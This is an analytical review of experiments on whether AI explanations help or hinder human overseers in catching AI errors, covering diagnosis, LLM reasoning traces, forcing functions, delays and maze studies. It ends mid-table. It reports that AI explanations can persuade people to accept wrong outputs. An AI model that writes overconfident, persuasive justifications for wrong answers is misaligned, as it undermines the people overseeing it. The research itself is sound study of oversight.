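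In one case the AI classified an unusual but benign mole as melanoma, citing in its written explanation that one half did not match the other. Asymmetry is a real warning sign for melanoma, and a layperson looking at an irregular mole would probably see it. GPT-4V rarely invented features. It more often cited ambiguous criteria that the image only partly met, and these errors are much harder to spot. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions to the model may have made it sound more confident.

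Written explanations nevertheless produced the largest overall gain, because the AI was right on five images out of six. If the changes in the table stayed the same, written explanations would give higher accuracy than the prediction alone for any AI that is right more than about 58% of the time. Participants averaged 75.8% with the AI's help, while someone who followed it on every image would have scored 83.3%. The explanations were too persuasive for an organisation that relies on people to catch the AI's mistakes, although a designer who cares only about accuracy might conclude that they were not persuasive enough.

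Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians, who had to name the disease in their own words. Wrong predictions had little effect on the physicians' accuracy, whatever explanation came with the predictions. Xu and colleagues attribute this to expertise, arguing that a physician uses an explanation to test a diagnosis they already have in mind, whereas a layperson uses it to form one.

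This may be true, but the experiment is weaker evidence for it than the numbers make it look. Without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so there were few correct diagnoses that a wrong prediction could change. Xu and colleagues therefore gave the same task to 320 medical students, and found that a larger share of them were "deferential", meaning they were right only when the AI was right. But someone who knows less dermatology will be wrong more often on the images the AI gets wrong, whether or not they defer to it.

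The physicians were also affected. When they saw the AI's suggestion before making their own diagnosis, the share who were deferential rose most with written explanations, by 19 percentage points. *AI Consilium* also cites a finding by Umerenkov and colleagues that explanations from a language model made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained a non-trivial number of errors.

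*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a study outside the laboratory in which 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions to advance or reject 48 early-stage innovations. Some evaluators worked without AI, some saw only its recommendation, and some saw a recommendation with a written rationale. Evaluators with AI were 19% more likely to make the decision it recommended, especially when it recommended rejection. The rationales made evaluators more likely to follow the recommendation but did not improve their decisions. Evaluators followed the rationales more when they were persuasive and consistent across the judging criteria.

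Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes at length from a later paper on the experiment. The paper is about "productive overrides", in which a person rightly goes against a flawed recommendation. According to that paper, written rationales suppressed such overrides by "substituting persuasive text for independent verification". Evaluators who saw rationales followed more of the mistaken recommendations to reject ideas that an expert panel would have advanced.

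The two papers also report different results. In the 2025 paper, evaluators given AI recommendations outperformed those without AI, whether or not the recommendations came with rationales. In the later one, only recommendations without rationales improved decisions. Both conclude that the rationales added nothing, so an organisation screening proposals this way has little reason to include them. However, decisions were judged by their agreement with the expert panel. Nobody yet knows which innovations will succeed, so some overrides that counted as mistakes may turn out to be right.

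### Arguments for and against the same answer

If one-sided explanations persuade because they argue only for the system's answer, an obvious remedy is to include arguments against it. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) compared such two-sided explanations with the kind language models usually give. They recruited high school graduates to judge answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem, so they had little besides the explanation to judge the answer by.

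Each participant saw eight answers from the language model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for each one they judged correctly. Participants were in five groups of 25. One group saw only the answers, and each of the others also saw either the model's full reasoning trace (the text it generates while working towards an answer), a summary of the trace, an argument written afterwards for the answer, or arguments for and against it.

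The table gives the shares of right answers that participants accepted and wrong answers that they rejected. Participants did not have to supply the right answer, so rejecting a wrong one was not a full recovery from the error. The last two columns give discrimination and criterion, calculated from the published rates.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | d′ | c |
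|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 45.8% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 42.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 53.1% | 0.54 | −0.19 |
| Reasoning summary | 66.0% | 49.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 46.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments persuade without informing, and that only two-sided explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures support only part of this. People who saw a trace or a one-sided argument became readier to accept answers, as the lower values of c show, while two-sided explanations left c almost unchanged. But people who saw traces accepted wrong answers no more often than people who saw nothing, and their d′, which measures the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, was the highest of any group. People who saw summaries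 improved on both right and wrong answers, a result that Palod and colleagues attribute only to two-sided explanations.

False trust, the measure in the paper's title, has the same problem. Palod and colleagues define it as the share of wrong answers among those a person judged right. It was highest, at 47.3%, in the group that saw no explanation, and between 40.9% and 43.9% in the other four groups.

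These results are tentative because there were so few participants. Each group made about 100 judgments of wrong answers. Even if those judgments were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of two-sided explanations on accepting wrong answers would run from a fall of about 21 percentage points to a rise of 7. The margin of error for a difference in d′ is about half a unit, larger than any of the gains in the table.

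Participants' ratings of the explanations are better evidence of persuasion in this experiment. They rated the one-sided arguments helpful 83.0% of the time and the reasoning traces only 56.5%, although the traces were the only text the model had produced on the way to its answer. When people found a trace helpful, they judged 86.7% of the answers to be right, and 55.8% of their judgments were correct. When they found it unhelpful, they judged only 35.6% of the answers to be right, and 66.7% of their judgments were correct. This is a correlation, and people may find a trace unhelpful because it accompanies a muddled wrong answer, but in that case they were using the muddle as information.

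According to Palod and colleagues, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) also found that explanations from language models made people rely more on answers to general-knowledge questions, whether those answers were right or wrong. Sources and inconsistencies reduced reliance on wrong answers. People can use visible flaws to spot wrong answers, and a company removes that clue if it polishes an explanation until nothing looks wrong with it.

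Two-sided explanations also have a drawback, because they include arguments against the system's right answers. Compared with one-sided arguments, they led people to reject 11 more of every hundred wrong answers but accept 6 fewer of every hundred right ones. If those rates held, one-sided arguments would give higher accuracy for any system that is right more than about 64% of the time. Two-sided explanations make most sense where accepting a wrong answer is much worse than rejecting a right one.

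Two-sided explanations also seem to suit people who are unsure. Participants who thought they might solve a problem given more time judged 64.0% of answers correctly with two-sided explanations and 47.4% with the answer alone. Participants who said they already knew the answer did better with the answer alone, judging 80.0% correctly, compared with 61.5% with two-sided explanations. These subgroups are smaller still, but the pattern is plausible, since someone who already knows the answer has little to gain from a good argument against it.

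### Trust, responsibility and reading time

The experiments so far compare what people accept but don't show why they accept it. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, tried to trace the steps between seeing an explanation and following bad advice. They asked 200 people to judge whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than $15,000. Participants gave a first answer, saw the AI's answer and could then change their own. About half also saw which features of the car had influenced the AI's answer. The original model was 98% accurate, so the researchers altered its inputs until it was right only half the time.

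On average, participants switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one 0.995 times in 12 and from a wrong answer to a right one 0.60 times. Consulting the AI therefore reduced the average participant's score by about 0.4 correct answers.

In Matschak and colleagues' statistical model, explanations made the AI seem more transparent. With their other attitudes held constant, people who found the AI more transparent were less likely to follow its wrong advice (coefficient −0.255). But they also considered it more competent and held it more responsible for the outcome, and both attitudes were associated with following more wrong advice. These indirect effects totaled +0.428, so the overall association between perceived transparency and following wrong advice was positive (+0.173).

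The overseer's sense of responsibility also matters to the persuasion argument. An overseer who feels that the machine is responsible for a decision has less reason to check it, however well or badly the machine's explanation is written.

However, the experiment does not show that explanations caused the harm. Matschak and colleagues randomly assigned people to see explanations or not, but they measured transparency, trust and responsibility with a questionnaire after the task. Someone who has just taken the AI's advice several times may rate it as competent to justify having done so. The randomised comparison itself gives weak evidence, because the correlation between seeing explanations and following wrong advice was only 0.105. That accounts for about 1% of the variation and, with 200 people, could easily be chance. Explanations had only a modest effect on perceived transparency (0.192),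 and multiplying this by 0.173 gives only about 0.03.

Many people also barely look at explanations, which complicates any account of how explanations influence them. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) analysed 283 people doing the student drop-out task. Participants gave a first answer, then saw the AI's suggestion, in most groups with an explanation, and gave a final answer. They spent less than five seconds on this second step in 44.8% of cases. One explanation also contained a hidden instruction to choose the option that went against both the data and the AI. Among participants who passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed it.

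This does not prove that people accept suggestions without reading the reasons. The hidden instruction was in the easiest case, where every participant had already chosen the right answer and the AI agreed, so they had little reason to read on. A quick look was not associated with worse results either. Final answers were right 75.1% of the time when people took under two seconds and 66.8% when they took over 20, presumably because people spend longer on cases they find hard.

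More worryingly, people spent only about 54% as much time on the AI's suggestion when it matched their first answer, other things being equal. They therefore look least at the explanation when it might be the only sign that they and the AI have made the same mistake.

Short reading times also limit the persuasion argument. If people do not read an explanation, its reasoning cannot persuade them, and it can only reassure them by being there or by looking detailed and professional at a glance. In the skin-image experiment, however, the form of the explanation made a measurable difference, so at least some participants must have read it.

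### Whether long experiments create the problem

Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, raise a different objection. Many of the experiments that found overreliance, including those by Bansal and colleagues, gave participants 20 to 50 similar cases in a row. Participants may start out careful, then get tired or bored and click through the cases. If so, the overreliance would be due more to the tedium of the studies than to the explanations.

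Zhang and colleagues tested this with 47 people who read 50 short biographies and chose each person's occupation with an AI's help. The biographies came in ten blocks of five, and the AI made one wrong prediction in each block. Some participants completed all the blocks in one session, while others waited at least an hour between blocks. In half of the conditions, coloured highlights explained the AI's predictions by marking the words that had influenced it.

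Participants became less careful over time. The share who accepted the wrong prediction rose by about 1.5 percentage points per block, or 13 points from the first block to the last, and they spent less and less time on each biography. Splitting the work into short sessions did not clearly help. Overreliance fell slightly over time only among people who had short sessions and no explanations, and with about a dozen people in each group, that may be noise. The short sessions were also a poor test because participants found ten separate sessions annoying.

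The newer experiments partly answer the objection. Participants judged only 12 images in the skin study and eight answers in the false-trust study, and explanations still made many of them more willing to accept advice. Fatigue also affects people whether or not they see explanations, so it can account for a difference between the two conditions only if explanations make tired people even less careful. Long series of judgments may therefore exaggerate how often people accept wrong advice in general, but they may have less effect on how much explanations increase that rate.

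Long series of cases are sometimes realistic. Someone who approves payments or reviews a software agent's changes may see hundreds of similar cases a week, so an experiment with 50 in a row may be closer to their job than one with eight.

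## The case for slowing decisions and making people think first

Overseers sometimes accept a wrong output that they could have recognised as wrong. A clinician who accepts a tool's all-clear on a head scan might have found the bleed by reading the scan without the tool. Researchers who favour slowing decisions think that in many cases of overreliance, people know enough to catch the error, but accepting is quick and nothing prompts them to use what they know. Better explanations won't help someone who accepts the output without reading them.

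The case for slowing decisions draws on dual-process theory, which describes thinking as either fast and intuitive or slow and deliberate. Fast thinking handles most decisions well, and experts depend on it. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applies the theory to AI advice and argues that people rarely weigh each recommendation and its explanation, because doing so takes effort. Instead, they decide whether to follow the system based on a general impression of how good it is. If the system is usually right, this works for most outputs but fails on the errors an overseer is there to catch.

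If the theory is right, an interruption should help people catch errors even when it gives them no new information.

### Forcing functions in medicine

The idea of a cognitive forcing function comes from emergency medicine. In *Cognitive forcing strategies in clinical decisionmaking* (2003), the physician Pat Croskerry argued that errors of thinking lie behind most misdiagnoses in emergency departments, and that doctors can learn to prevent them by monitoring their own reasoning. Some of the strategies are general, and others target a known error. For instance, a doctor who finds one fracture on an X-ray might make it a rule to look for a second.

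*Cognitive debiasing 2* (Croskerry, Singhal and Mamede, 2013) describes forcing functions of different strengths. Removing concentrated potassium solutions from hospital wards makes one kind of fatal mistake impossible there, whatever the staff are thinking. A rule such as "if this, then that" is weaker, and a nudge is weaker still. A *cognitive* forcing function works only if clinicians consciously apply it and make themselves consider alternatives. Teachers had long passed on such rules in the form of sayings, but researchers had rarely tested them, and the paper calls debiasing "an inexact science".

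*Dual Process Interventions for Diagnostic Reasoning Among Medical Students and Junior Doctors* (Lambe, 2018) reviewed 28 studies with 2,732 participants. The most consistently successful method was guided reflection, in which doctors list alternative diagnoses and look for evidence for and against each before they decide. In one study it helped residents (doctors in specialist training) with complex cases but not with simple ones. In another, guided reflection reversed errors that researchers had provoked by showing residents related information earlier in the day.

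However, in four of the five studies of guided reflection, the researchers told doctors in the comparison condition to diagnose quickly or go with their first impression. The results therefore show that reflection works better than deliberately rushing, but they are weaker evidence that it works better than diagnosing at an ordinary pace.

Simply asking doctors to take more care did little. Norman and colleagues (2014), one of the studies in the review, gave 204 residents 20 written cases and told some to be quick and others to be thoughtful. The thoughtful group took longer and was no more accurate. Other studies in the review suggest that extra thought needs something specific to work on:

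- Warning experienced doctors about misleading details had no effect. They made fewer errors when they picked out the detail that had most influenced them, set it aside and diagnosed the case again.
- A checklist of possible diagnoses made medical students more accurate, but a general checklist against bias did not.
- Residents who used a checklist to verify a diagnosis on a patient simulator improved only if they could go back and examine the simulator again.

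Of these studies, the experiment with misleading details best supports the idea that people fail to use what they know, because setting a detail aside gives them no new information. A list of possible diagnoses does add information, so the students may have improved because it reminded them of a disease they had not thought of. The simulator result suggests that an overseer may gain nothing from a pause spent rethinking the same output with no way to look at the evidence.

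O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, tested a checklist called SLOW, meant to slow doctors down. The letters stood for four prompts: whether they were sure, what was lacking, whether the opposite might be true, and what the worst case would be. Doctors and medical students answered ten online cases designed to trigger particular biases, and those with the checklist had to complete it after each case before going on. They averaged 2.8 correct answers, compared with 3.1 for those without it.

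Only 76 of the 300 people recruited gave usable answers, fewer than half of the 168 the researchers wanted. Even so, the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.94 fewer correct cases to 0.45 more, so a gain of one case in ten is unlikely. But the checklist didn't reliably slow people down. Those who used it took about 25 minutes and those who didn't took about 23, a difference that could easily be chance, and O'Sullivan and Schofield suspect that some clicked through the prompts. The trial is therefore a good test of whether a checklist makes people think slowly, but it tells us little about whether slow thinking helps. In separate interviews, doctors said they liked the tool and felt it made them more thoughtful.

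Two other publications give modest support at best. Lambe, Hevey and Kelly (2018), in *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, tested a short and a long version of guided reflection with 186 students. Neither improved diagnostic accuracy, and the students seldom changed their first diagnosis. Staal, Hooftman and Gunput (2022), in *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting*, pooled 26 studies and estimated that the tools improved accuracy slightly. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* notes that even where a diagnostic "time out" has helped residents, it is unclear whether the pause reduced bias or just gave them more time to assess the patient.

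### Making the algorithm wait

A doctor who uses a checklist has usually formed a first impression already, so the checklist can only prompt a second look. When the first impression comes from a machine, a designer can delay showing it. Software can also enforce the pause, whereas a busy doctor can ignore a mnemonic. The mixed results from medicine therefore don't rule out larger effects in human oversight of automated systems.

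Park, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy*, tested the simplest way to slow a decision, which is to make the algorithm take longer to respond. In online and in-person experiments, people did simple visual recognition tasks with an algorithm's advice, each using either the fast or the slow version. When the algorithm was slow, people followed good algorithms more and bad ones "somewhat less".

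In *Re-examining the role of time in human-algorithm interaction*, Park and colleagues (2020) use parole as their motivating example. They suggest that a slower response may be worthwhile when an algorithm is helping someone decide whether to release a prisoner, although it would merely be annoying in a word processor. They contrast this with decades of engineering to make computers respond faster.

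People followed good algorithms more and bad ones less. A general change in trust cannot explain this, since it would make people follow both more or both less. *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (2020) reports lower trust in slow algorithms, which would explain only why people followed the bad ones less. People seem to have become better at telling good algorithms from bad ones.

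But judging whether an algorithm is good is different from spotting its individual errors. Most overseers work with one system, which is usually right. If a pause helps them realise how good it is, they may follow it more in every case and catch fewer of its errors. The effect was also weaker for bad algorithms than for good ones, and the effect for bad algorithms is more relevant to catching errors.

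In interviews after the in-person experiment, participants said they used the wait to think about the task, consider how they and the algorithm were making their estimates, and compare the two. Supporters of delay would hope for this, but the evidence is self-reported, and nothing in the experiment's design required participants to think during the wait. An office worker with a long queue of cases might spend the same time reading email.

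### The meal experiment

Buçinca and colleagues compared three forcing designs against ordinary explanations and against no AI. Participants saw photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. They chose the ingredient to remove and then its replacement from separate lists of about ten. Someone guessing would pick the right ingredient to remove about 10% of the time and get both answers right about 1% of the time.

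The AI was simulated, so the researchers could decide when it failed. It was right on 75% of the meals. On the rest, it failed to recognise the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and suggested replacing the second highest, which contained few. The explanation listed the ingredients the AI had recognised and four possible replacements, with estimates of how much each would cut carbohydrates and preserve the flavour. People could therefore spot a wrong suggestion by noticing that the main source of carbohydrates was on the plate but missing from the list.

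In the two ordinary designs, the suggestion and explanation appeared at once, in one case with a statement of the AI's confidence whenever it was uncertain. The forcing designs used the same explanation but changed how people reached it:

- On demand: people saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button to ask for it.
- Answer first: people made both choices alone, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer.
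- Wait: for 30 seconds, people saw a message that the AI was processing the image, and then the suggestion appeared.

The researchers expected people in the waiting design to form their own answer and then check the AI's explanation against it. In the answer-first design, they hoped disagreement with the AI might make people curious about its reasons. They meant asking for advice to be the lightest of the three designs.

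The analysis covered 199 people recruited online. Each person used two designs and answered 12 scored questions with each. The AI was wrong on three of each 12. The table groups the ordinary designs together and the forcing designs together, as the main analysis did.

| | No AI | Ordinary explanations | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: person finds the right ingredient to remove | 49% | 8% | 27% |
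| AI wrong: person removes the ingredient the AI suggested | – | 64% | 48% |
| AI wrong: person removes some other wrong ingredient | – | 27% | 26% |
| All questions: right ingredient to remove | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| All questions: both choices right | 17% | 35% | 33% |

The first row is the best evidence for this view from the experiments so far. People working alone got about half the answers right, but on the same questions they got only one in 12 right when they had the AI's wrong suggestion and its explanation. The task was within their ability, and they could check the explanation against the photograph. Forcing recovered 19 of the 41 percentage points lost.

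With forcing, people who rejected the AI's ingredient also chose the right one more often, about half the time (27 out of 53) compared with under a quarter (8 out of 35) with ordinary explanations. People working without the AI were also right about half the time, which suggests that those who rejected its ingredient under forcing were looking at the plate and thinking for themselves.

Part of the improvement may come from people ignoring the AI rather than examining its explanation more closely. In the on-demand design, someone who never clicked the button was in effect working without AI and could not have been misled by it.

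The overall scores suggest that, per 100 questions, forcing helped people correct about five more of the AI's errors but also led them to reject about four more of its correct suggestions. The AI was wrong on 25 of every 100 questions. People found the right ingredient on about 2 of these with ordinary explanations and 7 with forcing. Their total scores were 56 and 57, so they must have got about 54 of the other 75 right with ordinary explanations and only 50 with forcing. Both groups would have done better by copying the AI every time, which would have given them 75.

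Forcing had less effect on the complete decision. When the AI was wrong, people got both choices right 3% of the time with ordinary explanations and 9% with forcing. The share who copied both of the AI's choices fell only from 30% to 26%, a drop that could be due to chance. People evidently found it easier to spot the ingredient the AI had missed than to choose the best substitute for it.

No forcing design did significantly better than another, but the three may still have differed in effectiveness. The sample sizes imply that each design had about 44 users and produced about 130 answers to wrong suggestions. Even if those answers were independent, a difference of ten percentage points between two designs could fail to reach statistical significance. The headline figure of 27% combines the 30-second wait with a design that required an answer and another that let people avoid the advice altogether,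 so it can't be used to determine what the wait achieved. An experiment would have to vary the wait and the thinking separately to test whether time alone helps.

Buçinca and colleagues also conclude that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped them most, but their figures support a weaker claim. People who liked and trusted a system less tended to catch more of its errors, but this may be because sceptical people check more. Average trust was 3.91 out of 5 for the ordinary designs and 3.72 for the forcing designs, and willingness to use the system often was 3.78 and 3.62, but neither difference was statistically significant. People found the forcing designs more complex, but not more difficult. Having no AI was by far the least popular option, although people working alone did best on the questions where the AI was wrong.

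Delays have drawbacks whether or not people dislike them. A 30-second wait on each of 200 outputs a day adds up to 100 minutes, and *Worth the Wait?* (2026) reports that long waits for AI answers made users less likely to keep asking. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using the strongest forcing functions on only the small share of cases where they are likely to improve the decision. A designer would need a way to predict which cases those are. The AI's own uncertainty is one possible signal, but it would miss errors the AI makes confidently.

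The participants were members of the public doing a low-stakes task for about $2.50, and the researchers excluded 49 people who kept choosing ingredients that were not on the plate. Professionals may check more carefully from the start, so forcing them to think may help less. Buçinca and colleagues expect the result to hold for experts, since they also rely on mental shortcuts. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most, so the effect may depend on who the overseers are.

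The experiment may also explain a pattern in Müller's review, where heatmaps helped people notice an AI's errors mostly when their task was to assess the AI. People have to study an AI's explanations to predict from them what it will do, so Buçinca and colleagues regard such prediction tasks as a strong forcing function in themselves. If they are right, experiments that use these tasks overstate how much explanations help people who are free to ignore them.

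Answering before seeing the AI's advice also does not protect a person from bad advice. Everyone in the car-price experiment by Matschak and colleagues answered first, and people still switched from right answers to the AI's wrong ones.

### Explanations that leave a step to the reader

A designer can also make people think by leaving out part of an explanation, so that they have to complete the reasoning themselves. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (De Jong, Paananen and Tag, 2025) reports two experiments that tested this. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest route through a network of points joined by lines labelled with their lengths. In the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar in short texts. Everyone received a suggested solution with no explanation, a partial explanation or a full one.

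People given partial explanations accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people given none, and people given full explanations accepted fewer still. If people already had what they needed to catch the errors and only lacked a reason to think, partial explanations should have worked best, because they left more for the reader to work out than full ones. The results fit a simpler account, in which people catch more errors when they receive more of the relevant information.

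Removing part of the explanation made people worse at catching errors in the route and grammar tasks, but in both tasks readers could check an explanation directly. Anyone can add up the numbers along a route, and someone who knows a spelling rule can compare it with the word. Full explanations may therefore have given these readers little reason to be careless. Leaving something out might help more in tasks where a complete, fluent explanation tends to persuade people.

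## The case that people check when checking is cheap enough

An overseer may accept an output unchecked even when neither persuaded nor hasty. Most outputs are right, checking takes time and effort, and the overseer has other work to do. Researchers who take this view think unchecked acceptance is often a choice about effort, so they expect a remedy to work only if it makes checking quicker, easier or more worthwhile.

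Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, draw on the idea from behavioural economics that people weigh the mental effort a task requires against its likely benefit. They suggest that many earlier experiments found no benefit from explanations because checking the explanation took about as much work as doing the task. They also interpret differently the cognitive forcing functions tested by Buçinca and colleagues, which may have worked by making it harder to rely on the AI.

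### When a check is worth making

A simple rule illustrates the view. An overseer should check an output when

(1 − p)dL > c

where p is how accurate the overseer believes the system to be, d is the chance that a check finds an error if there is one, L is the loss from a missed error and c is the cost of checking.

Suppose a reviewer believes that a system is right 95% of the time, that a check would find 60% of its errors, and that each missed error means 20 minutes of rework. By those estimates, a check saves an average of 0.05 × 0.6 × 1,200 seconds, or 36 seconds, of rework. It is therefore worth spending ten seconds inspecting a highlighted fault, but not a minute reading a page of reasons.

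The numbers are invented, but the rule implies that checking becomes less worthwhile as systems improve. At 99% accuracy, a check is worth only about seven seconds, so even the ten-second inspection isn't worthwhile. A reviewer who follows the rule will then accept everything and catch no errors. An explanation intended to encourage checking can also discourage it by making the system seem more reliable. If it raises the reviewer's estimate of accuracy from 95% to 98%, the value of a check falls from 36 seconds to about 14.

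Whether a check is worthwhile also depends on who bears the loss. If an error wastes 20 minutes of the reviewer's time but ten hours of a customer's, the same check is worth 36 seconds to the reviewer and 18 minutes to the customer.

The rule leaves out the harm that checking can do. If a reviewer mistakenly rejects 2% of the correct outputs they check, and each mistake also wastes 20 minutes, the expected loss is about 23 seconds per check. That reduces the original 36 seconds to 13.

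A compulsory wait reduces the extra time that checking takes only if the reviewer has something to check during the wait. Suppose the page of reasons takes a minute to read, and the reviewer can see it but can't accept the output for 30 seconds. Reading the page then adds only 30 seconds to the job, which is less than 36, so the reviewer has reason to read it. If the screen is blank during the wait, reading the page still adds a full minute afterwards. The wait also doesn't help much if the reviewer can answer email during it, because checking then takes time away from the email.

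The employer pays for the whole minute either way. Over 1,000 outputs, reading every page would take nearly 17 hours but save ten hours of rework. A wait that gets reviewers to do this check therefore makes sense only if errors harm the employer or the public more than they harm the reviewer.

### The maze experiments

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five online studies with 731 people. Participants chose which of four exits a maze led to, after a simulated AI suggested an answer that was right 80% of the time. People working alone in pilot tests were about as accurate, at 83.5%. Some participants also saw the AI's path through the maze, which went through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong. Everyone practised beforehand with feedback, so they had seen the AI make mistakes.

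The first study varied task difficulty. Half of its 340 participants worked on easy and medium mazes (grids of 10 × 10 and 25 × 25), and half worked on hard ones (50 × 50). Half of each group saw only the suggested exit, and the rest also saw the path highlighted on the maze. Without the highlighted path, people followed more wrong suggestions on medium mazes than on easy ones. Highlighting the path reduced overreliance on hard mazes but had no clear effect on easy or medium ones.

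The researchers gave another 170 people the same path as written directions, such as "left, up, right", to make the explanation harder to use. These people followed more wrong suggestions than people who saw the path highlighted, on both medium and hard mazes. They did no better than people who got no explanation.

The researchers then made errors as obvious as they could. On hard mazes, 16 new participants saw a highlighted path that stopped where it hit a wall, and 15 saw a path that turned blue from that point on. Overreliance was 0% in the blue condition.

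In a study of 114 people solving hard mazes, participants also followed fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus for correct answers was higher. Each participant earned one cent per correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other.

The table converts the main estimates into percentages. The published figures for these differences must be log-odds, since one interval extends past 150. The last column shows how overreliance would change if it started at a hypothetical 50%, with the 95% interval in brackets.

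| Mazes | Change | Overreliance falls from 50% to |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | Add highlighted path | 46% (10% to 84%) |
| Medium | Add highlighted path | 29% (11% to 58%) |
| Hard | Add highlighted path | 15% (6% to 29%) |
| Medium | Highlight path instead of describing it | 16% (6% to 36%) |
| Hard | Highlight path instead of describing it | 16% (7% to 33%) |
| Hard | Raise bonus from 1 to 50 cents | 28% (19% to 40%) |

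The payment study is the best evidence that people choose how much effort to put in, because only the reward changed. Participants usually earned $4 for 20 minutes. At that rate, if a check always finds the error, then by the rule a check is worth about half a second of pay with the one-cent bonus and 30 seconds with the 50-cent bonus. But in the first three studies, wrong answers didn't reduce participants' pay, and they still used the highlighted paths to catch errors. They must have cared about something besides money, and a few said they enjoyed the mazes.

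The results are weaker evidence that explanations help only when the task is hard. The interval for the effect on easy mazes is so wide that it includes the effect found on hard ones. The researchers also kept only easy mazes that all six people in a pretest could solve alone. Few people would follow a wrong suggestion on such a maze, so there was little overreliance for an explanation to reduce.

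Highlighting a path also makes an error both quicker to check for and harder to miss. Someone following a long list of written turns could easily lose their place. The written directions may therefore have failed because people checked and missed the error, rather than because they decided not to check.

The blue paths are of limited practical use, because software that colours a path after it crosses a wall has already detected the error and could reject the answer without a human. Designers could use the same idea where an automatic test can flag a possible error that only a person can confirm, but then some warnings would be false. None of the 15 people in the blue condition followed a wrong path, but with so few people, that result is compatible with nearly one person in five doing so at least once.

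The fifth study measured how much people valued explanations by having 76 participants choose between doing a maze with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits and doing it with an explanation for fewer. They gave up about 19 more credits (about two cents, or six seconds' pay) for a highlighted path than for written directions. They also gave up 17 more credits for highlighting on medium mazes than on easy ones. This shows that people will pay to save effort, but someone who wanted quick reassurance would make the same choices as someone who wanted to check.

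Mazes may also be an unusually favourable case. Vasconcelos and colleagues had earlier preregistered two experiments in which people answered questions from Wikipedia passages of one or five paragraphs. They stopped both early because the effects seemed small. Many participants said they had skimmed the longer passages for key words, so the version meant to be hard was not much harder. In pilot tests, details such as a progress bar also affected the results.

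In *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, Vasconcelos acknowledges that developers have few explanation techniques that make checking much less work than doing the task, and says "maybe we need to build some."

### Explanations that let people verify an answer

An explanation that is quick to inspect can still be useless. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. Fok and Weld compare the maze to a class of mathematical problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. A person may need many attempts to find the way out, but can follow a proposed path and see at once whether it crosses a wall.

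Small changes to the question can remove this advantage. If the task is to find the nearest of three exits, a path to one exit doesn't show that the others are further away. Fok and Weld expect people to benefit only if the AI shows the shortest path to each exit. Even in the original task, a path that crosses a wall shows that the explanation is wrong, but another path to the same exit may exist.

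An explanation's form matters less than whether the reader can use it to verify the answer. A highlighted sentence from a trusted source can confirm where Albert Einstein was born, but highlighted praise in a film review can't confirm that the review is positive, because the critic may go on to call the film terrible. The AI would then have given a plausible reason for a wrong answer. An AI can also give a bad reason for a correct answer, and a person who notices may reject the answer or have to solve the problem from scratch.

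Fok and Weld therefore consider it largely unimportant, for a single decision, whether an explanation describes how the system really reached its answer. People often reach an answer by intuition and construct an argument for it later, and that argument can still be checked. An overseer deciding whether to accept one answer may not need a faithful account of how the system produced it, though an engineer debugging the system does.

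If people can verify answers perfectly, even a poor system is useful. In one of Fok and Weld's examples, a person who is 80% accurate alone works with an AI that is right only 10% of the time. The person accepts every right answer from the AI and solves the other cases alone, so the team is right 82% of the time (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.8).

Fok and Weld sorted 29 experimental tasks from earlier papers by whether the explanations let people verify the AI's answers. In all five tasks where the explanations allowed this, the person and AI together outperformed either alone. In 21 of the other 24 tasks, the pair did not outperform both. In the remaining three, the pair did, but people performed just as well when they saw only the AI's answers and confidence, without explanations.

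The split may be so neat because Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed verification, and they didn't test their classification independently. They classed written reasons for LSAT questions as unverifiable, although Cohen and colleagues later found that people with such reasons could outperform the AI. In a fairer test, other people who didn't know the results would rate how easily they could check each explanation, and researchers would then see whether the ratings predicted how much each explanation helped.

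### Evidence alongside the answer

Designers can also make checking easier by giving people the evidence itself. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people judged an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims, such as whether a windmill can ever generate as much energy as it took to build. Half the verdicts were wrong. Everyone saw the AI's verdict and its certainty, and could open two evidence documents on the same screen. One group also saw written reasons for the verdict, and another saw written reasons for the AI's uncertainty. For each claim, participants chose either to use the verdict or to do more research.

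| Written explanation | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used | Opened all the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
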